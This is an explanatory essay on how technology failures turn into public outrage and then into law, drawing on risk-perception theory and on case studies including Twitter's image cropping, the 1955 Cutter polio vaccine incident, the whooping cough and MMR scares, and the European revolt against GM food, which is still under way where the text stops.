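# Public outrage after AI failures and its effect on safety regulation

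## How a technology failure turns into outrage and then into law

Some technology failures anger the public for years and lead to new laws, while others pass almost unnoticed or cause an uproar that fades without changing the law. The amount of harm done is a poor predictor of which will happen. Psychologists, sociologists, lawyers and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to chemicals, nuclear power and disasters. Their ideas also apply to artificial intelligence (AI).

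Two failures by social networks show that public outrage can end in new laws or only in a change to the product. In 2018 the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used a Facebook app to get private information on as many as 87 million people. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) recounts how the scandal turned the public and then lawmakers against Facebook. California and the European Union later passed tougher rules for technology companies. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's automatic cropping showed McConnell both times. Accusations of racism spread worldwide, according to *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023), and Twitter soon gave up the algorithm, but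 the law didn't change. Facebook's failure was arguably larger, though that explains less of the difference in outcome than one might expect.

### Anger, fear and risk

Moral outrage is anger at a perceived wrong, aimed at someone held to blame, with a wish to see them punished or stopped. Fear needs no culprit: people fear earthquakes, and nobody wants an earthquake punished. An estimate of risk needs no emotion at all. Analysts usually get one by multiplying the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, so that a likely small harm and an unlikely large one can come out equal. A person can be furious with Facebook and expect no harm from it. (Psychologists have also tested whether people feel outrage at machines as they do at people and firms.)

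Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, expressed the gap between experts and the public as the formula risk = hazard + outrage. Hazard is what experts mean by risk, the expected number of deaths a year. Outrage is everything else about a risk that upsets people. In *Twelve Principal Outrage Components*, Sandman (1991) writes that a risk seems worse when it is coerced, industrial, exotic, memorable, dreaded, catastrophic, unknowable, controlled by others, unfair or morally charged. It also seems worse when the people providing information are untrustworthy and those in charge do not respond to complaints.

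Sandman (2013), in *Outrage versus moral panic*, ranks trust, control and responsiveness well above naturalness and dread among these factors. He based the ranking on about forty years of consulting. He also wrote software to predict outrage, but he adjusted its formulas until the totals matched cases he had already worked on, so the match is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. The plus sign is also not literal, since deaths and indignation have no common unit. But the central idea has some experimental support. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave people invented news stories about a public agency. In two experiments, readers of stories full of distrust and controversy rated the risk higher than readers of calm ones, although the facts about the risk were the same.

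Sandman uses "outrage" to mean a mixture of disapproval and fear, which is broader than moral outrage. Dread and unfamiliarity can frighten people without giving them anyone to be angry with, whereas unfairness, dishonesty and a refusal to listen point to a wrongdoer.

### From accident to alarm

A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand how trains crash, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained the difference by signal value, which is how strongly an accident suggests that a risk is unknown or out of control, regardless of the damage it did.

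Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) expanded this idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radioactivity released, yet the accident devastated the company that ran the plant and brought stricter regulation and stronger public opposition to the whole industry. Later events can also carry signals, as when officials resign on grounds of conscience and people conclude that managers are hiding something. If reactions depend on signal value, they should be strongest after failures of new and poorly understood systems, whatever the death toll.

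Slovic's idea concerns what people read into an event. Kasperson and colleagues add how the news of it changes as it spreads. Borrowing from communications theory, they treat scientists, regulators, the news media, activist groups and circles of friends as transmitters, each of which strengthens some signals and drops others before passing them on. News has more effect when it is plentiful, dramatic or disputed by experts, and when it uses words with strong associations, such as "dump". People's responses then affect sales, politics and trust, and others react to those effects in turn. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French rivals celebrated, but then sales of the cheese from every producer fell by more than a quarter. The process can also reduce concern. In 1988, smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt were serious and well-documented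 hazards, yet the public was fairly calm about them.

This is more a framework than a theory, as its inventors said. A full theory would explain why one risk grows in public discussion while another shrinks. The framework also leaves unclear whether the coverage outgrows the risk or the risk itself increases, an old ambiguity that an article from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research body, describes as a choice between "louder" and "riskier". One step in the process has experimental support. In work that Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe, Moussaïd and colleagues passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain of people, and the risk it described grew as people retold it.

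*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how such growth can feed on itself. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Two social processes can amplify this effect. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, they repeat what others say to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. Together, these produce an availability cascade, in which repetition makes the risk seem more plausible, more repetition follows, and doubters fall silent. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

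Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a dump where the Hooker Chemical Company had left more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. The canal overflowed in 1976, and the local press began to report residents' worries. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, began going door to door. She came to lead the homeowners' association and worked to keep the story in the national news, at one point planning to take a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol. That August the state declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families. Scientists soon suggested that officials had overstated the danger, but anyone who questioned the alarming data risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 someone leaked a study that had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists later discredited it,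 but by then it had been on the front page of *The New York Times*. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

Slovic's idea of signal value attributes a reaction to the event itself, so two similar accidents should draw similar reactions. In Kuran and Sunstein's account of cascades, much of the reaction comes from how people influence one another, so similar accidents can draw different reactions depending on who speaks first, whether an activist like Lois Gibbs emerges, and what people risk by disagreeing. A cascade can also spread a true belief. Kuran and Sunstein count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples and grant that such campaigns often bring long-neglected problems to light.

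### From alarm to law

Governments cannot address every problem at once, and political scientists study how a problem gets their attention. In 1984, John Kingdon explained this partly through focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that force a problem onto the political agenda. He also applied the term to powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences, which Birkland (2018) argues was too broad. Thomas Birkland's own definition, from the 1990s, covers only events that are sudden and fairly rare, that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, that hurt a particular place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. An oil spill fits this definition, but technology scandals often do not, because insiders may know about them months before the public does and the harm may fall on users everywhere. Culpepper and colleagues therefore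 drop the last two conditions and treat corporate scandals as focusing events.

In 2023 they also tested whether a scandal creates public demand for regulation, by surveying 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States twice. In the second round, some read a news article about Cambridge Analytica and others read a neutral one about a retailer. The scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries and made the issue matter more to readers personally. Among the centrists and conservatives who read it, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36% to 50%, and among progressives it rose from 53% to 63%. Readers also became much angrier, and based on their statistical analysis, they attributed nearly all of the effect to that anger. This last result calls for some caution, because the researchers assigned the articles at random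 but could not assign the anger. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have annoyed readers independently of the scandal. The survey also cannot show whether the anger would have lasted until a vote in parliament.

Even when the public demands action, legislators need a bill to pass. Kingdon's policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. Love Canal had all three. Television and newspapers publicised the problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, had begun drafting a law on contaminated sites before the 1978 stories. Politicians also had their own reasons to act. New York's governor, Hugh Carey, faced a close election in 1978, and two years later President Carter needed Carey's support against Edward Kennedy for the Democratic nomination.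 On Kingdon's account, what passes depends heavily on what somebody has already drafted, which may not suit the failure that opened the window. Failures do not automatically lead to laws. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, note that the effects of focusing events vary over time and between policy fields. Scholars also disagree about whether laws made after a crisis are worse than other laws.

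Anthony Downs, an American economist, was more interested in why attention ends. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divides the life of a public problem into five stages, the issue-attention cycle:

1. Before the problem is public, conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event, or something else, brings alarm, along with great confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.
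3. People come to see the cost. A real solution would take a lot of money and also sacrifices by large groups, because the arrangements behind the problem benefit millions.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened, others are bored, and by then a newer issue has usually reached its second stage.
5. The problem enters a long twilight, with occasional revivals. Any agencies and programmes created while interest was high usually survive.

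Downs thought problems were likely to go through this cycle if they hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and don't stay exciting. The cycle doesn't require a focusing event. Downs and Kingdon also explain the ending differently. In Downs's account, people turn away because they have realized what solving the problem would require, while in Kingdon's, a policy window can close for a reason as ordinary as an election.

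Downs worked from his own impressions. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) looked for the pattern in 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then fell, but in the five areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, it averaged 66% more afterwards than before. This evidence is indirect because, as Peters and Hogwood admit, a new agency does not always mean a new policy. Still, it supports Downs's account of the fifth stage, in which public anger has passed but the agencies it produced remain.

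### Moral panic

People often call a public reaction a moral panic when they think it is foolish. The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea, which describes a reaction that is out of proportion to a threat and directed at a group or thing cast as a danger to society. Sandman, who says he knows little about the theory, takes five marks of a moral panic from Wikipedia: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. He contrasts moral panic, which majorities typically feel about an offensive minority (the "folk devils" of the literature), with outrage, which ordinary people feel about the powerful. A large technology company is powerful, so it doesn't fit the usual description of a folk devil.

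Researchers can observe four of the five marks of a moral panic with polls and counts of newspaper stories. The fifth, disproportion, is harder because they must also measure the real size of the threat and compare it with the reaction. Nobody has that measurement for a new technology, which is a problem for claims of a moral panic over ChatGPT.

Even at Love Canal, which has been studied many times, it is debatable whether the public's fear was proportionate. Kuran and Sunstein considered it unproven that the waste had ever posed a significant risk to anyone, citing follow-up research by New York's health department, among others. If they were right, the fear in that neighbourhood far exceeded the danger. But they were judging one site on the evidence available in 1999, while Superfund dealt with dumps across the country. Kasperson and colleagues reject the contrast between "true" and "distorted"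 risk altogether. They argue that a count of deaths and injuries leaves out real damage, such as lost confidence in institutions, and that public alarm partly makes up for the omission. Even without accepting that view, it is hard to judge a reaction by the recorded harm, because an accident that hurts few people may be good evidence that a worse one is coming. If regulators then prevent the worse one, the record will show a large reaction to an accident that did little harm.

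### Judging the response

A law's cost doesn't determine whether it addresses the cause of the failure or removes the danger. Asking five separate questions about a law is therefore more useful than asking only whether it was an overreaction.

1. Did it address the cause of the failure? In 1984 the EPA took action on ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Amid public anxiety about food and groundwater, it concentrated on those two, although it knew that leaded petrol was also exposing people to significant amounts.
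2. Was it proportionate to the risk? Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund by 1994. The fair comparison is with the harm from all the sites the law covers, including any it prevented.
3. What did it displace? Money and attention spent on one hazard are not available for another. A response can also add a danger: after Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest phases of running one.
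4. Did it last? An agency may outlive the anger that created it and yet lack the budget to do its work.
5. Could it be corrected? In 1980 a panel appointed by Governor Carey reviewed the Love Canal evidence and endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects. Its findings had no appreciable influence on what followed.

Most of this theory comes from famous cases, which is a weakness. Kuran and Sunstein chose Love Canal as an example of costly error, and they admit in a footnote that telling a vivid story takes advantage of the habit of mind they describe. Culpepper and colleagues point out that people observe only some of the possible political scandals, because the media pass over many others, sometimes only because there is too much other news that week.

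Many AI failures never become widely known. Projects such as the AI Incident Database had recorded thousands of incidents by 2023, according to Shaffer Shane, who argues that people make an incident as much as they find one. The Twitter user had found a test that anybody could repeat, and others did, even with characters from *The Simpsons*. The results were still clear as screenshots in a news story. Many other failures, such as a wrongly refused loan, can't be repeated or shown in this way. A set of famous cases therefore over-represents failures that moved from specialist or local notice to broad public anger. Such cases can show how that happened, but not how often similar failures drew little attention. A feature that all the famous cases share may be just as common among the forgotten ones.

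## Vaccine scares, from the 1955 polio vaccine accident to MMR

Doctors give vaccines to healthy children, often at the ages when epilepsy, autism and other conditions first appear. Some children will fall ill soon after an injection by chance, and their parents cannot tell whether the vaccine caused the illness. To find out, researchers have to work out how many children would have fallen ill anyway. In 1955 American epidemiologists did this within weeks and traced an outbreak of polio to one company's vaccine. In the later scares over whooping cough vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, the research took years and did not confirm the lasting harm that parents feared.

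### The Cutter incident

Polio is a viral infection that can paralyse the limbs and the breathing muscles. In 1952 nearly 60,000 American children caught it and more than 3,000 died, according to Michigan Public's *Can't Help Falling In Love With A Vaccine* (2021). Jonas Salk, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, made a vaccine by treating the virus with formaldehyde, which killed it but left it able to provoke immunity. On 12 April 1955 scientists announced that a large field trial had succeeded, and the government licensed six manufacturers the same day.

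The government later relaxed the safeguards used in the trial. For the trial, each batch had to pass safety tests by the manufacturer, Salk and a federal laboratory, and the charity running it bought only from the two largest producers. This care was justified, since four early batches had failed their tests. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) explains that once the vaccine was licensed, the federal laboratory released most batches after reading the manufacturers' records. It had finished its own tissue culture tests on only about half of them. The records covered only the batches a company wanted to sell, so regulators didn't see how many it had discarded. That number would have shown them that formaldehyde quite often left some virus alive.

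Cutter Laboratories in Berkeley, California, sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. Offit (2005), in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*, blames poor filtration, which left in debris from the cells used to grow the virus. The debris shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde meant to kill it. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Offit's book, notes another cause, which is that the manufacturers did not completely understand the process they were using.

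On 25 April the Public Health Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter vaccine. Reports of five more cases arrived from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General, the head of the service, asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company alerted its distributors within an hour. Vaccination with other companies' products continued until 7 May, when the Surgeon General recommended a halt while scientists inspected every plant. By then people had received more than four million injections.

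The evidence against Cutter was unusually clear. Among first- and second-grade pupils who received its vaccine in school clinics, the Public Health Service expected about five cases of polio, based on earlier years, and found 35. Among those who received Eli Lilly's vaccine, it expected 24 and found 29, a difference that chance could explain. In 43 of 55 paralytic Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb, much as it did in monkeys that researchers had deliberately infected. Cutter cases also appeared in parts of Idaho where nobody had seen other polio that season.

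Epidemiologists traced much of the damage to particular lots. In *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall reported 152 cases per 100,000 injections for two lots combined, compared with 12 to 15 for the other school lots linked to any cases. They counted 204 cases in all, of which 79 were in people who had received the vaccine, 105 in their families and 20 in the wider community. About three-quarters of these people were paralysed, at least for a time, and 11 died.

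Later totals differ. Offit gives 70,000 mild infections, 200 people with severe and permanent paralysis, and 10 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) also gives 10 deaths, but 164 cases of severe paralysis. The official count of 204 is far below 70,000 because it included only cases that doctors had diagnosed and reported as polio, and most infections with the virus are too mild to be diagnosed.

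Cutter's vaccine may not have been the only one that caused polio. Langmuir and colleagues strongly suspected one lot from Wyeth Laboratories, although repeated tests found no live virus in it. Dhawan and colleagues attribute 37 cases to Wyeth's vaccine and write that a report on them stayed confidential. Langmuir and colleagues published their suspicion in January 1956, but it never became part of the popular account of the accident.

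#### New rules and returning confidence

The Public Health Service rewrote its testing rules in May 1955. Manufacturers now had to take samples in a uniform way and test for live virus at two critical points, one of them after bottling. The service also made its minimum requirements compulsory, sent scientists to work in the plants, and in June replaced its small control laboratory with a larger Division of Biologics Standards. It put more weight on tests during production than on repeating a final test, because the failure had started in the process. The first re-approved vaccine was available by mid-May, but supplies were so short that CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns* dates the return of polio vaccination to the autumn. (The CDC, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is the federal public health agency.)

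These changes dealt with the fault investigators had found. By November 1955 Langmuir and colleagues had no evidence against any lot released under the new standards. In PharmaLive's *Polio Vaccine Found Safe And Effective 60 Years Ago*, the historian David Oshinsky says there has been no contaminated polio vaccine since. That is true of live polio virus in Salk's vaccine, but the CDC has estimated that 10–30% of the polio vaccine given in the United States between 1955 and 1963 contained SV40, a monkey virus from the kidney cells in which manufacturers grew the polio virus. Regulators began testing for SV40 only after it was discovered. Most later studies found no link between the contaminated vaccine and cancer.

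The health secretary, Oveta Culp Hobby, and the director of the National Institutes of Health both stepped down, but the public was calmer than their departures might suggest. NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956) reports a National Opinion Research Center survey of 2,379 adults, interviewed between June and August 1955, that asked who or what was to blame for the "difficulty and delay" in supplying the vaccine. Of those interviewed, 34% blamed somebody. Only 9% blamed the federal government and 6% Cutter, while 12% blamed an unidentified "they". People who had attended college were far more likely to blame somebody than those with only a grammar school education (53% against 21%), apparently because they knew more about who was involved. A question about paralysed children, rather than delay, might have drawn more anger.

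Parents' confidence did fall. In April, 84% of parents told Gallup they planned to have their children vaccinated. *More complicated than I thought, part 2* (2021), a blog post on the old polls, gives May figures of 79% for liberal parents and 60% for conservatives. Many of the rest were undecided. That summer, 17% of parents in the NORC survey expressed doubts or fears about the vaccine, but only about half of those seemed to have lost faith in it altogether. Among parents of children aged six to nine, the share who had had a child vaccinated or expected to that year rose from 59% in interviews before mid-July to 72% in later ones. Part of that rise may be due to a change in the sample, because the later interviews included more people from big cities.

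Historians disagree about how much the incident damaged public confidence in the vaccine. Oshinsky thinks it barely reduced enthusiasm. Stephen Mawdsley argues in Process History's *Hesitancy against Hope* that it undermined confidence, which Salk and his sponsor, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, then had to rebuild. The foundation ran focus groups, made a film for cinemas and handed out badges reading "Get Salk Shots Now". In 1956 Elvis Presley received his injection backstage at *The Ed Sullivan Show*.

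Parents also had good reasons to return to vaccination. Polio came back every summer, the authorities had named the faulty product and withdrawn it, and there was soon evidence that the vaccine worked. Langmuir and colleagues reported that in upstate New York in 1955, paralytic polio struck 4.0 per 100,000 vaccinated children aged six to ten, compared with 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated children of the same age. Nobody can separate the effect of these figures on the recovery from that of the badges.

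### The whooping cough vaccine

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection that is most dangerous to babies. The vaccine used in the 1970s, usually combined with those for diphtheria and tetanus, contained whole killed bacteria. It often caused fever, which sometimes brought on a seizure. In 1974 three doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in London, Kulenkampff, Schwartzman and Wilson, described 36 children seen there over 11 years whose neurological illnesses they thought the combined vaccine had caused.

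This was a case series, a set of patients with no comparison group, so it could raise a suspicion of harm but not show whether vaccinated children developed such illnesses more often than others. No factory had made a mistake, and there was no bad lot to withdraw. If the vaccine did damage the brain, it did so too rarely for anything but a very large study to detect.

Newspapers and television covered the story, parents campaigned for compensation, and some doctors publicly doubted that the vaccine was worth its risks. In Britain, the share of children receiving it fell from about 80% to about 30% within a few years. Large epidemics followed, peaking in 1978 and 1982, with more than 60,000 reported cases in England and Wales in each of those years.

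The British government had meanwhile commissioned a study of young children admitted to hospital with serious neurological illness. Its first main results, in 1981, suggested that such an illness followed about one injection in 110,000, and that permanent damage followed perhaps one in 310,000. The second estimate was based on only a handful of children. In 1988, after months of expert evidence, an English judge ruled in *Loveday v Renton* that the claimant had not shown that the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage in young children. A 1991 review by the US Institute of Medicine also found too little evidence to conclude that it did.

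Genetics later explained some of the cases. In 2006 Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain disease doctors or families had attributed to vaccination. Eleven had mutations in the gene SCN1A, which can cause a severe epilepsy that begins in infancy. In such a child, a fever after vaccination may set off the first seizure, although the disease would have appeared anyway. The parents were right about the order of events, and some may have been right about what triggered the first seizure, but they understandably mistook vaccination for the cause of the disease.

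Gangarosa and colleagues (1998) compared countries that had kept up whooping cough vaccination (Hungary, Poland, East Germany and the United States) with countries where it had faltered after a loss of confidence, including Britain, Japan and Sweden. They found the disease 10 to 100 times less common in the first group. Countries differ in how well they record whooping cough, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Events within single countries are more convincing evidence. Japan suspended the vaccine in 1975 after two infants died following injections, then resumed it for older children, but few parents had their children vaccinated. In 1979 Japan had about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths from a disease that had almost disappeared there.

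Anti-vaccine movements, which Gangarosa and colleagues blamed, are too simple an explanation for some of these countries. Sweden's health authorities dropped the vaccine in 1979, partly because they doubted that it still worked well. In Japan, the government ordered the pause. Officials can also frighten parents by stopping a vaccine as a precaution.

### The American law of 1986

The United States kept its vaccination rate high but nearly lost its supply of DPT vaccine because of the scare. In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary that showed severely disabled children and presented the vaccine as the cause. Parents who met through the programme founded a pressure group, Dissatisfied Parents Together. The film gave viewers the kind of vivid example that feeds an availability cascade.

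It also led families to sue over the whooping cough vaccine, which the Cutter case had made easier. In a trial two years after the 1955 outbreak, Offit writes, the jury found that Cutter had not been negligent, since all the manufacturers had struggled to kill the virus reliably. But the judge had told the jurors to hold the company liable anyway if its vaccine had caused the harm. That rule made sense in the Cutter case, where the vaccine had plainly caused the harm. In the whooping cough cases, juries had to decide whether the vaccine was the cause before scientists had an answer. Claims multiplied in the early 1980s, prices rose steeply, and companies stopped making the vaccine.

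Most Americans were not alarmed about vaccines. Marist Poll's *A Vaccine and a Vial* describes a 1985 poll in which only 3% of respondents named vaccines among their top three health risks. The pressure for a law came from a small group of angry parents, doctors worried about shortages, and manufacturers worried about lawsuits. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 gave each group something it wanted.

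Under the Act, a family that believes a vaccine has injured a child must first apply to a federal compensation scheme, where it does not have to prove that anybody was careless. If the injury appears on an official table and began within a set time after the injection, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it; otherwise the family must provide evidence. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. Special masters, who are lawyers attached to a federal court, decide the claims after hearing medical evidence, though Offit mistakenly describes the decision-makers as a panel of scientists, epidemiologists and clinicians.

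The scheme therefore pays some families whose children the vaccine did not injure. The first table listed brain disease and lasting seizures after whooping cough vaccine, and the scheme compensated many such claims before the government narrowed the table in 1995. Offit, a vaccine researcher, thinks the scheme saved American vaccine manufacturing. Critics object that it shields companies from lawsuits and that contested claims can take years. Both views have merit, although the lawsuits that the scheme replaced were also slow, and families who lost them got nothing.

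The Act also required doctors to report certain illnesses after vaccination, which led in 1990 to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Anyone can submit a report, and a report does not show that the vaccine caused the illness. Investigators use the reports to identify possible problems to study. In 1999, reports to the system drew attention to infants who developed a blocked bowel after receiving RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The CDC recommended suspending its use, investigators confirmed that it caused some of the cases, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October, about a year after it reached the market. Between 2005 and 2008, some young people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after receiving the meningitis vaccine Menactra, but two studies covering more than two million vaccinated adolescents found no link.

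Japanese researchers also developed a vaccine that used only selected parts of the whooping cough bacterium, and Japan introduced it in 1981. The United States licensed a vaccine of this type for infants in July 1996. FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002) notes that it causes fewer side effects, but researchers later found that its protection fades sooner. A fear of brain damage that studies did not confirm helped to produce this newer vaccine, a compensation scheme, and a warning system that has caught a real hazard.

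### The MMR paper

In February 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues, most of them at the Royal Free Hospital in London. It described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. In eight cases the parents or a doctor linked the first behavioural symptoms to the MMR vaccine. The paper stated that it had not proved an association, but at a press conference Wakefield said that children should have three separate injections instead of the combined one.

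This was even weaker evidence than the 1974 series. British children had their first MMR injection soon after their first birthday, and parents often notice the signs of autism in the following year. Many autistic children would therefore show their first signs soon after vaccination even if the vaccine played no part. Several of the 12 patients' families had also come to the hospital because they already suspected the vaccine, so the sample was not random.

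Coverage did not peak until 2001 and 2002, when reporters repeatedly asked the prime minister, Tony Blair, whether his baby son had received the vaccine and he declined to answer. Few of the reports were false, but much of the coverage gave Wakefield's supporters and critics similar space, and together the reports misled people about the balance of evidence. When Cardiff University researchers surveyed the British public in 2002, about half of respondents believed that the evidence was equally strong on each side, and fewer than a quarter knew that most of it favoured the vaccine.

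In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Uptake of the whooping cough vaccine had fallen much further, but measles spreads so easily that about 95% of people need to be immune to stop it. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008. In 2013, an outbreak around Swansea, in Wales, made more than a thousand people ill, many of them older children who had missed the vaccine during the scare.

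Large studies soon tested the idea. Madsen and colleagues (2002) followed more than 530,000 Danish children and found no more autism among those who had received MMR than among those who hadn't. Hviid and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with more than 650,000 children and again found no increase, even among those with an autistic brother or sister. The researchers did not choose at random which children were vaccinated, and no study can exclude an effect in a very small number of children. But if MMR caused a substantial share of autism cases, studies of this size would have shown it.

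Findings about Wakefield's conduct discredited the original paper. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported in *The Sunday Times* that Wakefield had been paid to look for evidence for lawyers suing MMR's manufacturers, and that some of the children were involved in the case. Ten of the authors then withdrew the suggestion that the vaccine might be to blame. After a long hearing, Britain's medical regulator found in 2010 that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and had subjected children to invasive tests they did not need. *The Lancet* retracted the paper that February, and the regulator later struck him off the medical register. In 2011 the *British Medical Journal* called the work a fraud, which Wakefield denies.

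Uptake in England had been rising for six years by the time of the retraction, so the retraction cannot have started the recovery. It also did not end the belief that MMR caused autism. Parents who had watched a child change after an injection did not need a journal article to convince them, and some took Wakefield's punishment as a sign that the authorities had something to hide. He moved to the United States and in 2016 directed *Vaxxed*, a film that accused the CDC of concealing a link between MMR and autism.

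In February 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent about twenty years promoting the idea that vaccines cause autism, became the US health secretary. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In November the CDC changed its web page on autism, which had stated that vaccines do not cause it. The new text called that statement "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out that vaccines given in infancy cause autism. Kennedy told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change. No vaccine could meet this standard, because studies can show that any effect is very small but cannot show that it is zero.

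The United States recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, its highest total in over thirty years, and three people died. The belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism was only one reason parents had refused it. In January 2026 Kennedy's department shortened the list of diseases it recommended vaccinating every child against, but kept measles, mumps and rubella on it.

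## The European revolt against genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, often from another species, to give the plant traits such as resistance to insects or weedkiller. People have eaten them since the mid-1990s, and nobody has confirmed an injury to a consumer from an approved one. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences compared disease trends in North America, where these foods were common, with those in western Europe, where they were rare. It found no difference that suggested harm, though such a comparison would miss a small effect. By then Europe had kept the crops out of almost all its fields and most of its shops for nearly twenty years.

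### Beef, soya and potatoes

For years British ministers told the public that beef was safe despite bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people under 42 had developed Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a similar illness in humans. Government advisers now thought exposure to BSE was the most likely cause. Harriet Harman, speaking for the opposition, complained of "too much reassurance and too little action" (Hansard, 1996). Dorrell still told Parliament that the chief medical officer would keep eating beef. The European Union (EU) banned British beef exports a week later, and the human disease eventually killed about 180 people in Britain.

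That November, the first ships carrying modified soya beans from the United States reached Europe. Monsanto, an American chemical company, had designed the beans to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. American and European regulators had approved them, as Ibrahim reported in *Genetic Soybeans From the U.S. Alarm Europeans*. American farmers did not separate them from ordinary beans, and soya was used in 30,000 foods, according to The Independent. As a result, shoppers could not recognise the new beans or easily avoid them.

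In Britain, the Consumers' Association wanted the government to force producers to label genetically modified food, Sainsbury and Asda were looking for unmodified soya beans, and the frozen food chain Iceland called Monsanto "irresponsible" (Arthur, *Modified soya under attack*, 1996). The German branches of Unilever and Nestlé promised not to use that year's American crop (Down To Earth, *Mean bean*, 1996).

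The lack of choice seems to have mattered. The Conversation's *GM foods big biotech is quietly winning the war* points out that two British supermarket chains sold purée made from genetically modified tomatoes without incident in the mid-1990s. The cans were clearly labelled and cost less than ordinary purée. Despite the label, the purée also disappeared from the shops once newspapers took up the subject.

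Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, helped set off the revolt in August 1998, when he said on the television programme *World in Action* that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes were never sold, and he had not published the work. The institute, where he had worked for 37 years according to The Independent, suspended him within days, which gave newspapers a second story, about a scientist punished for speaking out. The affair returned to the news in February 1999, when 20 scientists from around the world took his side, as FWi's *Scientist defends GM potato study* (1999) reported.

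Pusztai's potatoes contained a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that can deter insects, and the rats ate them for 10 or 110 days. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, sent the available data to six anonymous reviewers and published the result as *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999). The modified potatoes had almost 20% less protein than the ordinary ones, so rats on the long trial needed a supplement, and a poor supplement could have caused the differences between the rats. The researchers also seem to have known what each rat had eaten when they took the measurements. The Royal Society advised against drawing any conclusions from the work, and said that even a perfect experiment on one type of potato could not show whether GM food in general was harmful. *The Lancet* published part of the research that October. Its editor, Richard Horton,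 said in a press report reposted by IATP, an American farm policy institute, that this was "not a vindication" of Pusztai's earlier claims.

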